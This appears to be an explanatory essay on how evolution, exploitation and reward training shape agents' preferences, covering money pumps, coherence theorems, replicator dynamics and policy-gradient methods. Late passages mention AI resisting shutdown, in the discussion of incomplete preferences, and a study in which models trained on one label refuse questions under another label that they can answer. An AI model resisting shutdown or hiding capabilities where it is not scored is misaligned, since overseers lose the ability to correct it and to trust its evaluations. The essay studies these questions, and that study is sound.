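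Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) showed that in almost every game, some distortion of preferences benefits the agent that has it, provided that others can see it. A small distortion moves the agent slightly away from its best reply, which barely lowers its payoff because payoffs are flat near a maximum. The opponent's reaction has a much larger effect. For example, if a firm's distorted preferences lead it to produce 4.1 instead of 4, it loses 0.01 while its rival stays at 4, but gains about 0.2 once the rival cuts its output to 3.95. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, they also tracked the whole distribution of preferences over time instead of checking only whether particular populations are stable.

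#### Whether others can see the preferences

Rivals cannot react to a firm's preferences if they cannot see them. When a relative-profit type is hidden in a population of profit maximizers, its rival still produces 4. The relative-profit type produces about 4.7 and earns 15.4. The profit maximizers rarely meet it and still earn 16, so the relative-profit type dies out.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) compared hidden and visible preferences while allowing every possible preference. When preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so everyone appears to maximize material payoff. When preferences are visible, a stable population must be efficient, which in the duopoly means each firm produces 3 and earns 18.

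This seems to contradict Koçkesen and colleagues, whose winning type earns 13.5 against itself, but they allowed only two types. With more types available, newcomers could match the incumbents' output of 4.5 when facing them, earning 13.5, and produce 3 against one another, earning 18. The newcomers would therefore spread. An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes could behave this way, since every output is optimal for it. Such an agent satisfies every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, though it hardly has preferences in the ordinary sense.

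A visible commitment can also replace a preference. A firm that always produced 5 would do as well against a profit maximizer as the relative-profit type does. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, preferences that take others' payoffs into account are no longer the only evolutionarily stable outcome once agents can commit to actions like this. So a population that seems to care about others' profits may consist only of agents following fixed habits.

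#### Meeting one's own kind

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let agents meet others of their own type more often than chance would imply, as relatives and neighbours do. Let κ be the probability that a member of a rare type meets its own type. Alger and Weibull found that selection then favours agents who maximize

(1 − κ) × (payoff against the opponent's actual strategy) + κ × (payoff if the opponent played one's own strategy)

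The second term resembles a moral test because it depends on what would happen if the other agent did the same. In the duopoly, two such agents each produce 12/(3 + κ), which is 4 when κ = 0 and they are ordinary profit maximizers, and 3, the efficient output, when κ = 1. No agent needs to know κ, because agents whose preferences give the second term the wrong weight earn less and disappear.

Alger and Weibull take κ as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete without an account of how preferences affect who meets whom and how those meetings in turn shape preferences.

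The material payoff is profit in every version of the duopoly, but selection leads to quite different behaviour.

| What spreads, and under which conditions | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output of whichever firm earned more | 6 | 0 |
| One of two visible preferences, for profit or relative profit | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Any hidden preference, random meetings | 4 | 16 |
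| Any hidden preference, κ = 1/2 | 3.4 | 17.6 |
| Any visible preference, if a stable population exists | 3 | 18 |

In each row, the firms' behaviour fits some fixed utility function, so they would pass a consistency test. But that function has to agree with profit only in the hidden, random case. Evolved preferences can therefore be coherent and still differ from the payoff they were selected for. Inferring either the preferences or the success criterion from the other requires knowing who meets whom and what they can see.

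### Selfish learners in repeated games

The same question arises for agents that learn, since a learner may try to improve something other than its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of learners who play many rounds of the cooperation game described earlier, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Each player's strategy gives a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner repeatedly considers a small change to its strategy and adopts the change if it would raise the learner's own payoff against the current opponent.

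McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random starting strategies, stopping each run when neither player had changed strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of the runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended with both players always defecting.

They then replaced one of the two learners with one that pursues efficiency and fairness. The new learner mostly accepts changes that raise the sum of the two payoffs when they are close together, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs now ended up cooperating, although the other learner was still selfish. Starting from mutual defection, the new learner begins to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff. It then moves toward cooperating only in response to cooperation, until cooperating gives the selfish learner its highest payoff. In another game, where taking turns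 yields 1.25 a round and constant cooperation yields 1, more than 99% of selfish pairs ended up with 1, while more than 99% of mixed pairs learned to take turns.

McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules evolve and found that the result depended on how often agents revised them. When agents revise their learning rule about as often as their strategy, selection favours selfish learning, because a fair learner loses payoff by cooperating before the other player has adapted. When they revise the rule much more slowly, selection acts on long-run payoffs, and non-selfish learners regularly invade selfish populations in most of the classic two-player games.

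The successful invader in these simulations is a learner without coherent preferences over strategies. Against an opponent who always defects, it may cooperate a little more because that raises the total payoff, then undo the change because it has opened a gap between the two players' payoffs. No fixed ranking of the two strategies explains both changes. Yet it does better in the long run than the selfish learner, which at any moment ranks its strategies by its own payoff alone.

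## Whether exploitation removes inconsistent agents

The fair learner in those simulations could do without a fixed ranking of its strategies because it paid nothing to switch between them. The money pump argument describes what can happen when an agent does pay to switch. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C, then B, then A again, and the agent accepts each time. After three swaps it has A again but has lost 3 units, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

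Violating independence can cost money too. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a version of the Allais problem in which two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. Option 1 pays $1 million on 90 or above, and option 2 pays $5 million on 91 or above. Many people prefer option 2, although they would take a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Such a person pays a cent to switch from option 1 to option 2. If the first die shows a 9, option 1 has become a sure $1 million, so she pays another cent to switch back. If it shows anything else, she wins nothing under either option and has lost a cent. In both cases she ends up with less money than if she had kept option 1 throughout.

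### From irrational to extinct

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that agents like these are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms this way. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the trader ever turns up. It matters a great deal if the claim is that inconsistent agents lose out and disappear. That is a prediction about a population, and it needs several things to be true:

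- Exploiters exist, and they can tell what other agents prefer.
- They get to offer the right trades in the right order. The agent above is safe if nobody ever offers it B for C.
- The agent doesn't see the pump coming or refuse to trade.
- Losses make an agent's rule less likely to spread. Under free copying they need not, since agents may copy poorer peers as readily as richer ones.
- Consistency costs less than it saves.

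The populations that circled among three prospects earlier never paid for doing so, because copying was free.

An agent that looks ahead can escape the simple money pump. Suppose it knows all three offers and knows that refusing one ends the trading. It prefers A to B, so it would accept the last offer. If it accepted the second offer, it would therefore end up with A after paying 3 in total, and it would rather keep C. So it accepts only the first offer, paying 1 for C, which it prefers to what it had.

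Looking ahead doesn't always help, though. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describe pumps that work against agents with foresight. One way to build such a pump from the same preferences is to ask for the money first. The agent can have A now for 1, or wait. If it waits, it can have B for free, and if it turns B down, it gets a free choice between A and C. It knows that it would choose C at the end, and it prefers B to C, so waiting means getting B. It would rather pay 1 for A than get B for free, so it pays, even though it could have had A for free by waiting and turning B down.

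Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, showed that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. An agent that refused every trade would also be safe, but their result is less trivial because the behaviour also meets a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They needed two further conditions to derive from opportunism that choices follow an ordering and satisfy the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Exploiters could therefore remove every vulnerable agent from a population and still leave inconsistent ones.

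An agent can also become consistent and keep losing resources. *One path to coherence* considers an agent that resolves its cycle by making its preferences conditional on what it has, so that it wants C when it has A, B when it has C, and A when it has B. Its choices now fit a utility function, as the car buyer's did after relabelling, but it still pays 3 per round. Exploitation favours agents that keep their resources, which is not the same as satisfying the axioms.

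### When consistency pays for itself

Suppose every condition on the list holds except perhaps the last. Agents meet traders, a share e of whom are exploiters. An inconsistent agent loses L to each exploiter it meets, while consistency costs c per meeting, for instance in time spent checking new choices against old ones. If the agents' shares follow the replicator equation, then

d/dt ln(consistent share / inconsistent share) = eL − c

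and consistency spreads only if eL exceeds c. With L = 3 and c = 0.1, more than one trader in 30 has to be an exploiter. If 10% are, consistent agents grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 46 meetings each. If only 2% are, the consistent agents die out.

Exploiters also depend on there being enough inconsistent agents. Let v be the share of agents that are inconsistent, and suppose exploiting costs a trader 0.6 more per meeting than honest trade does. Exploiting then earns 3v − 0.6 more than honest trade, so it becomes less profitable than honest trade once fewer than 20% of agents are inconsistent. Exploiters then dwindle, and when they fall below one trader in 30, inconsistency spreads again because inconsistent agents avoid the cost c of being consistent. If both groups follow the replicator equation, the shares cycle forever, and on average 20% of agents are inconsistent. Lowering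 c reduces the average number of exploiters but not the average share of inconsistent agents.

The forum post *Agency and Coherence* argues that coherent agents create selection against incoherent ones. It describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes, some of which undo the work of others. In a lifeless environment, these replicators fall into traps only by chance. Once coherent replicators exist, they seek out the incoherent ones as a resource, which raises e. This extra pressure should ease as victims become rare, unless the exploiters can survive on other resources.

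The post adds that AI models mostly train alone, without rivals that exploit them, so the pressure toward consistency is gentler but will still add up over enough training. That is right only if the models lose more from being inconsistent than they would from avoiding it. Otherwise, more training makes them less consistent.

A commenter on the post compared two agents racing to finish a task. One is always consistent and takes 1 unit of time per step. The other takes 0.99 units but makes an inconsistent move in 1% of steps. If one such move loses the race, the faster agent still wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99^68 is about 0.505. The result also depends on how much an inconsistent move sets the agent back. If the faster agent only has to repeat the step, it averages 0.99/0.99 = 1 unit of time per successful step, so both agents take the same average time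 on tasks of any length.

### Whether capable AI will look coherent

Yudkowsky predicts in his Arbital essay that sufficiently optimized agents will look like expected-utility maximizers to us, even if nobody exploits them. In his example, an agent spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley, because it prefers each city to the one before. The agent or its programmers may notice the waste, or reinforcement learning may favour behaviour without it. Strong and general optimization should then remove the loop, provided it can do so "at a reasonable computational cost", which is the same condition on c as before.

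Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect consistency. An agent might assign a theorem some probability, then think of a helpful lemma and assign a higher probability to the theorem and lemma together, although a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. He claims that people won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, because any violation easy enough for them to predict is easy enough for the agent to eliminate. He allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that don't harm the agent, and systems that become powerful by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power. Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the usual argument from exploitation to expected utility.

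The essay also appeals to a "powerful family of theorems", an appeal the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes. The argument he attacks starts from the claim that, according to these theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. The argument then assumes that advanced AI won't pursue such strategies and concludes that it will maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the results cited for the first claim and found that none of them establishes it.

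| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
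| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a proof that an agent's preferences contain no cycle if it has a fixed price for switching between any two possible worlds and never pays overall when a series of switches returns it to the world where it started. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that an agent without cyclic preferences may still be far from maximizing expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics. Shah thought that critics had already pointed out the gap about completeness, and that an argument for AI risk first has to show that AI will have goals at all.

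*Let's look for coherence theorems* later made the disputed claim precise and proved that it is false in general. The claim can fail when an agent cannot randomize. Suppose three policies yield utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither of the first two dominates the third. Yet whatever probabilities the agent gives the two worlds, one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 1.5, so an expected-utility maximizer never picks the third. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two, it gets 1.5 on average in each world, so the coin toss dominates the third policy.

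Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but Yudkowsky's prediction could still hold, because optimization might remove costly inconsistencies even if no theorem guarantees it. How much inconsistency it removes depends on the costs. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that there is pressure toward coherence, but says that for all we know it is often too weak to matter. Even full coherence would not determine an AI's goals. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's own actions and history as well as the resources it ends up with.

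### Incomplete preferences

Completeness can fail even for agents that have to pick something, and a series of picks can reveal the failure. Thornley's test is to slightly improve one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If so, she has a gap in her preferences, which violates completeness.

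A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. An agent that decides each offer by a coin toss makes both swaps a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 25 cents per trader.

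The agent can avoid losing that money, however. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album. The circular agent at the start of this section would stop after one swap, because B is worse than the A it gave up. Thornley shows that an agent with gaps can follow the policy without ever acting against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. It must remember what it has turned down, and that memory is part of c.

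Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more generally that agents following his rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen. Under this rule, an agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, and may pick any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point.

Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build AI that doesn't resist being switched off, so it matters whether they last. Petersen argues that they do. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it is walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and could equally have picked the water. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on theories of agency, objected that switching an AI off depends on what it actually does. He argued that an agent under Petersen's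 rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. In a population, both descriptions can be accurate. If a thousand such mules each pick a plan, about half walk to the hay and half to the water. Each mule behaves consistently and neither group can be exploited, so exploitation doesn't push the population toward the same preferences.

Agents with incomplete preferences might still complete them to capture gains they would otherwise miss. Wentworth had argued that a market or committee can be safe from exploitation without maximizing any utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew that argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using an example in which two people share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping.

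| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have mushroom and are offered these two changes in that order, they keep mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to it. They do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they have anchovy as often as before. If the contract moves 20 pizzas in 100 from mushroom to anchovy and another 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, both gain an average of 0.2 in utility per pizza. A pair that gives up both vetoes ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ordering.

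In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition explains why systems with valuable resources resist pumping, but gives them no similar reason to complete their preferences. The other replies that incomplete preferences make them pass up gains. This can matter even without exploiters, because a committee that gains more can grow faster. But Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only agents who veto any trade that looks worse at the moment, without looking ahead. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for such short-sighted agents to sign contracts for the sake of the future, but they think this is realistic when a designer, evolution or a training algorithm sets the preferences beforehand. The contract also depends on how often each offer will come up, and if its two parties disagree about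 that, there may be no probabilities that both would accept.

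## How training by reward departs from free copying

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. A developer can therefore penalize an AI model's wasteful inconsistencies directly, without waiting for others to exploit them. The reward is a success criterion, which free copying lacks, but in their simplest forms the two processes follow nearly the same equation.

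### One learner as a population of actions

Cross learning, named after the economist John Cross, is a rule for a learner that picks its action at random, with a separate probability for each action. After each reward r, a number between 0 and 1, the rule moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction θr of the way toward 1 and shrinks all the other probabilities by that fraction.

Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.8, B always gives 0.4, θ = 0.1, and the learner starts out equally likely to choose either. If it chooses A, the probability of choosing A again rises from 50% to 54%. If it chooses B, that probability falls to 48%. The average change is +0.01 per trial. The replicator equation gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1 per unit of time, so one trial corresponds to a tenth of a unit.

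*Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) showed that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where each step is tiny and trials are frequent. Good and bad luck then average out before the probabilities have moved far. They don't average out when steps are large. For example, if θ were 1, a single reward of 1 would commit the learner forever to the action it had just tried.

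*Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) studies populations of Cross learners. The ordinary replicator equation describes such a population when every agent has the same probability of choosing each action. When agents differ, the population's average behaviour can settle at an equilibrium while the agents still behave differently from one another.

### Which policy gradients match the replicator equation

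Neural networks often learn from reward by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the simplest case, each action has one adjustable number, its logit, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared how the logits change under the two processes, where π_a is the probability of action a:

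Replicator equation: logit of a changes at the rate payoff_a − average payoff

Plain policy gradient: logit of a changes at the rate π_a × (payoff_a − average payoff)

The extra factor π_a slows learning about rare actions. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A goes from 1% to 99% in about 9 units of time under the replicator equation and about 108 under the plain policy gradient. Going from 0.1% to 99.9% takes 14 units under the replicator equation and about 1,000 under the policy gradient.

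With fixed payoffs, both methods still arrive at A. The difference matters more when payoffs change. Hennes and colleagues tested a learner in matching pennies, where it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. They also gave the learner a third action that always lost. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of rounds, then tails. Under the plain policy gradient, the learner's shortfall compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while under the Hedge algorithm it stayed constant. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, the plain policy gradient's average behaviour did not reach the equilibrium, although the replicator equation's does.

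Some policy gradients match the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues' algorithm, NeuRD, drops the extra factor. If every action has its own logit and the learner is given the reward each action would have received, NeuRD is identical to Hedge, and for tiny steps it follows the replicator equation. The natural policy gradient has the same effect for such a learner, because it measures step size by the change in the probabilities instead of the logits.

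In practice, a learner usually sees only the payoff of the action it took. NeuRD then has to divide by that action's probability to compensate for how rarely the learner tries it, which multiplies the update by 100 for an action with a probability of 1%. The extra factor in the plain policy gradient cancels this division. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that NeuRD's updates therefore vary more than the plain policy gradient's. In a large neural network, the same parameters also produce every answer, so raising the probability of one answer changes the others too. The replicator equation is then at best an approximation under any of these methods.

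### Imitators as one learner

A population of copiers can also be equivalent to a single learner trained by reward. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) considers agents who each meet a random peer and switch to its option with a probability equal to the peer's payoff, regardless of their own payoff. The index of attractiveness is then ψ(a,b) = a − b, which adds up along chains, so the population favours the option with the highest average payoff. The paper proves that a very large population of this kind changes exactly as a single Cross learner does on average, with each agent acting as one trial of one action.

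The main example is a simplified model of honey bees looking for a nest. A scout inspects a site and then dances for a time proportional to the site's quality, and other scouts visit the site advertised by the first dance they come across. The swarm then follows the replicator equation divided by the average payoff, so it takes the same path as under the undivided equation, but at a different speed. The swarm as a whole learns like one reinforcement learner, even though no bee in the model compares two sites.

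In simulations with ten sites and noisy inspections, 500 scouts were enough for the swarm to find the best site. Much smaller swarms often chose a worse one, though they always ended up agreeing.

The swarm finds good nests only because scouts dance longer for better sites. If they danced longer for sites with red entrances instead, the same copying would make the swarm equally good at finding red entrances. We can therefore use the equivalence to explain how a population pursues a success criterion, but not to determine what that criterion is.

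### Why a fixed score rules out cycles

Suppose a trainer gives each rule i a fixed score s_i, and that between any two rules, agents switch more often to the one with the higher score. Three rules cannot then beat each other in a circle, because

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero. The rule with the highest score is therefore a Condorcet winner, and a large population converges on it if at least some agents use it at the start.

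In training by reward, the strength of agents' response to a given gap in scores does not matter, as long as they move toward the higher-scoring rule. Under free copying, ψ had to add up along chains because agents responded to single outcomes. In training by reward, the trainer reduces each rule to a single score before any copying takes place, so this requirement no longer applies.

A similar argument covers policy gradients in networks of any size. If the reward is fixed and the steps are small and accurate, the expected reward never falls, so once it has risen, the model cannot loop back to its earlier state. The model may still get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse.

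Cycles can return in at least two ways, even though the trainer still supplies a score.

#### Scores that depend on the opponent

In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself, so a strategy's score changes as the model changes. Soma and colleagues' equivalence still holds here. A population of imitators who play one another acts like a single learner in self-play.

This does not always cause a cycle. Soma and colleagues also simulated foragers at two sites of equal quality that became less rewarding as they got more crowded. About 80% of the foragers settled at the site less affected by crowding, a split that made the two sites equally rewarding. But rock-paper-scissors has no such stabilizing effect, and Hennes and colleagues show that both the replicator equation and the plain policy gradient cycle in that game.

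When a model plays a zero-sum game against an exact copy of itself, its average score is zero whether it is improving, getting worse or cycling through the same strategies, so the trainer may not notice if the model isn't improving.

#### Comparisons of single noisy scores

Cycles can also return if scores vary from run to run and the trainer only compares which of two models scored higher. Suppose three models' possible test scores match the payoffs of prospects A, B and C, which beat each other in a circle when agents copied whoever got more, except that each of C's scores is 0.3 higher. C now has the highest mean, 5.3 against 5 for the others, but 0.3 is too little to change the outcome of any single comparison, so the cycle remains.

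Averaging the scores before comparing them removes this effect. If the trainer compares averages of two runs, C beats B in 42 of 81 equally likely cases and beats A in 43. For C to win 90% of its comparisons, the trainer needs to average about 200 runs. Copying in proportion to the gap between single scores would also favour C, because the gaps average out over many meetings.

Comparing single scores can work well when the noise is similar for every option. In Soma and colleagues' simulations, agents who switched to the option of any peer with a higher score found the best site faster than the dancing bees did. The noise had the same spread at every site, and Schlag showed that this rule doesn't lower expected payoffs under that condition.

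### Populations and leagues of models

Some earlier training methods literally copied models. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, several models train in parallel with different settings, such as the learning rate, which determines how large their updates are. The trainer periodically scores them all. In one common version, the trainer then replaces the weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour) and settings of each model in the bottom fifth with those of a model in the top fifth. It changes the copied settings slightly, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

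Suppose two models out of ten have a setting that always puts them at the top. If we ignore the small alterations, two more models copy that setting at each scoring, so the number using it rises from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and then 10. A model in the middle neither copies nor is copied, even if it beats most of the others. Whether a model copies or is copied therefore depends on its rank in the whole population rather than on a meeting with one peer.

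If the score is fixed and accurate, this procedure cannot favour model A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can still favour the wrong models, because the score measures how good a model is now, which may not match how good it will become. For example, lowering the learning rate often improves a model's score immediately but slows its later progress, so the population may adopt low learning rates too early.

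League training deals with the cycles that come from self-play, where a model that trains only against its latest version may learn to beat that version but lose the ability to beat older ones. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II and described in 2019. DeepMind kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents. The main agents played against the whole league, with more games against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

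Rock-paper-scissors shows why old opponents help. A player who always picks the best reply to the opponent's last move can be made to cycle through the three moves forever. If two players each pick the best reply to everything the other has played so far, their moves keep changing, but the proportions of rock, paper and scissors each approach one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these proportions approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. So a league can steer training toward the equilibrium that a copying population reaches only on average.

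Traders who profit from inconsistent agents become fewer as those agents become rare, but the number of league exploiters doesn't fall, because the trainer maintains them whether or not they win. However, league exploiters search only for ways to beat the main agents at StarCraft, so they can miss violations of transitivity in choices that don't affect who wins.

#### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

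In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly trained language models by policy gradient, updating one model at a time using many sampled answers instead of many models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. The model gives several answers to the same question, and each answer is scored by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. This score resembles the replicator equation's payoff minus average payoff, estimated from a handful of answers, but the update still contains the extra factor of the plain policy gradient.

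Evolutionary search still uses copying between variants, which are often programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to existing programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Programs with high scores become starting points for further changes, and the system also keeps some that differ from the top scorers. Unlike pure imitation, the search isn't limited to what is already in the population, because the language model can suggest code that no existing program contains. If the evaluator is fixed and reliable, the argument against cycles applies too.

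### Scored copying among language-model agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when payoffs guide copying among many AI agents that also affect one another's payoffs. It simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays games on the user's behalf. Three small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the assistants' strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The models were instructed to be either collective (for example "altruistic") or selfish (for example "opportunistic"), and each wrote 512 strategies for every combination of game and instruction.

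The three games last 20 rounds each, and in every round each player either cooperates or defects:

- In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

In every generation, each user plays four games in randomly formed groups. The user then looks at one random peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction, but not the peer's strategy. A user who switches draws a new strategy from the set that matches the new model and instruction. Each user's model and instruction also have a 0.25% chance each of changing at random.

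A user copies a peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and payoffs range from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy half the time. At the largest possible gap, the worse-off user copies with probability 0.73 and the better-off user with probability 0.27. The index of attractiveness is close to half the gap, so this is nearly proportional copying.

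Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
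| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, users who copied higher earners ended up poor, much like the firms that copied their more profitable rival until neither made a profit. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction took over 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. But when its selfish strategies played the public goods game only with one another, their welfare was nearly the lowest possible.

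Part of the reason is that a contributor to the public good gets back 50% of the contribution in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help because some happen to consist entirely of collective users, who then earn more and attract imitators. This explanation is doubtful insofar as it depends on lucky groupings, because the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out the luck. Nearly proportional copying also responds mainly to average payoffs, however much individual payoffs vary. Many strategies cooperate only if enough others did in the previous round, and this may matter more, since one player makes up a third of each opponent's co-players in a group of four but only one sixty-third in a group of 64.

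The scores did not produce a single ranking of models and instructions. In the common resource game with groups of four, Gemini served 84% of users, split about evenly between the two instructions. The results are averages over many generations and runs, so they cannot show whether individual populations cycled, although Willis and colleagues describe the populations as fluctuating around an attractor.

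Real users may not copy in this way. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what those others earned, since earnings are harder to observe. Users also differ in their circumstances, and a rule that works well for one may not suit another. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) shows that when players differ, copying others by payoff puts an upper limit on cooperation. Players who instead judge a change by their own prospects can exceed that limit. Policy-gradient training resembles the second case, because a model learns from rewards for its own actions.

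### The assumptions of free copying, method by method

All these methods use an outside score, but they depart from free copying in other ways as well.

| Method | Random peers? | Only the outcomes of a pair matter? | Whole rules copied? | No outside score? | Large population? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient with a fixed reward | No peers | No, each reward counts relative to an average | No, probabilities shift gradually | No, fixed reward | One model, many samples |
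| Self-play | No, copies of the model | No, as above | No, as above | No, reward depends on the opponent | One model, many games |
| Population-based training | No, low scorers copy high scorers | No, rank among all models matters | Yes, with altered settings | No, usually a fixed test | Usually tens of models |
| League training | No, often opponents that are hard to beat | No, results against many opponents matter | Only to store old versions | No, reward depends on the league | A few learners, many frozen copies |
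| Evolutionary search with a language model | No, high scorers come up more often | No, scores across the database matter | In part, with edits | No, automatic evaluator | Many programs, one or a few models |
| Payoff-guided imitation in Willis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Model and instruction, not the strategy | No, game payoffs | 512 users |

Only the last method keeps the random pairwise meetings of Cubitt and Sugden's model, but its payoffs come from games with other agents rather than a game against nature.

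### Choices that nobody scored

A fixed score ranks whole rules, but it depends only on what those rules do in the situations where the trainer scores them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that show how little such a score can reveal about behavior in other situations. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses if they are labeled B. Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. After this first stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

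Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although it could clearly answer the questions. When they rewarded answers to label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused all questions with label A. The same pattern appeared in larger models.

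In another experiment, each character would answer questions only up to a certain year, which differed between characters. Training the model on questions labelled 2025, and then on questions labelled 2026, improved its accuracy on each year in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

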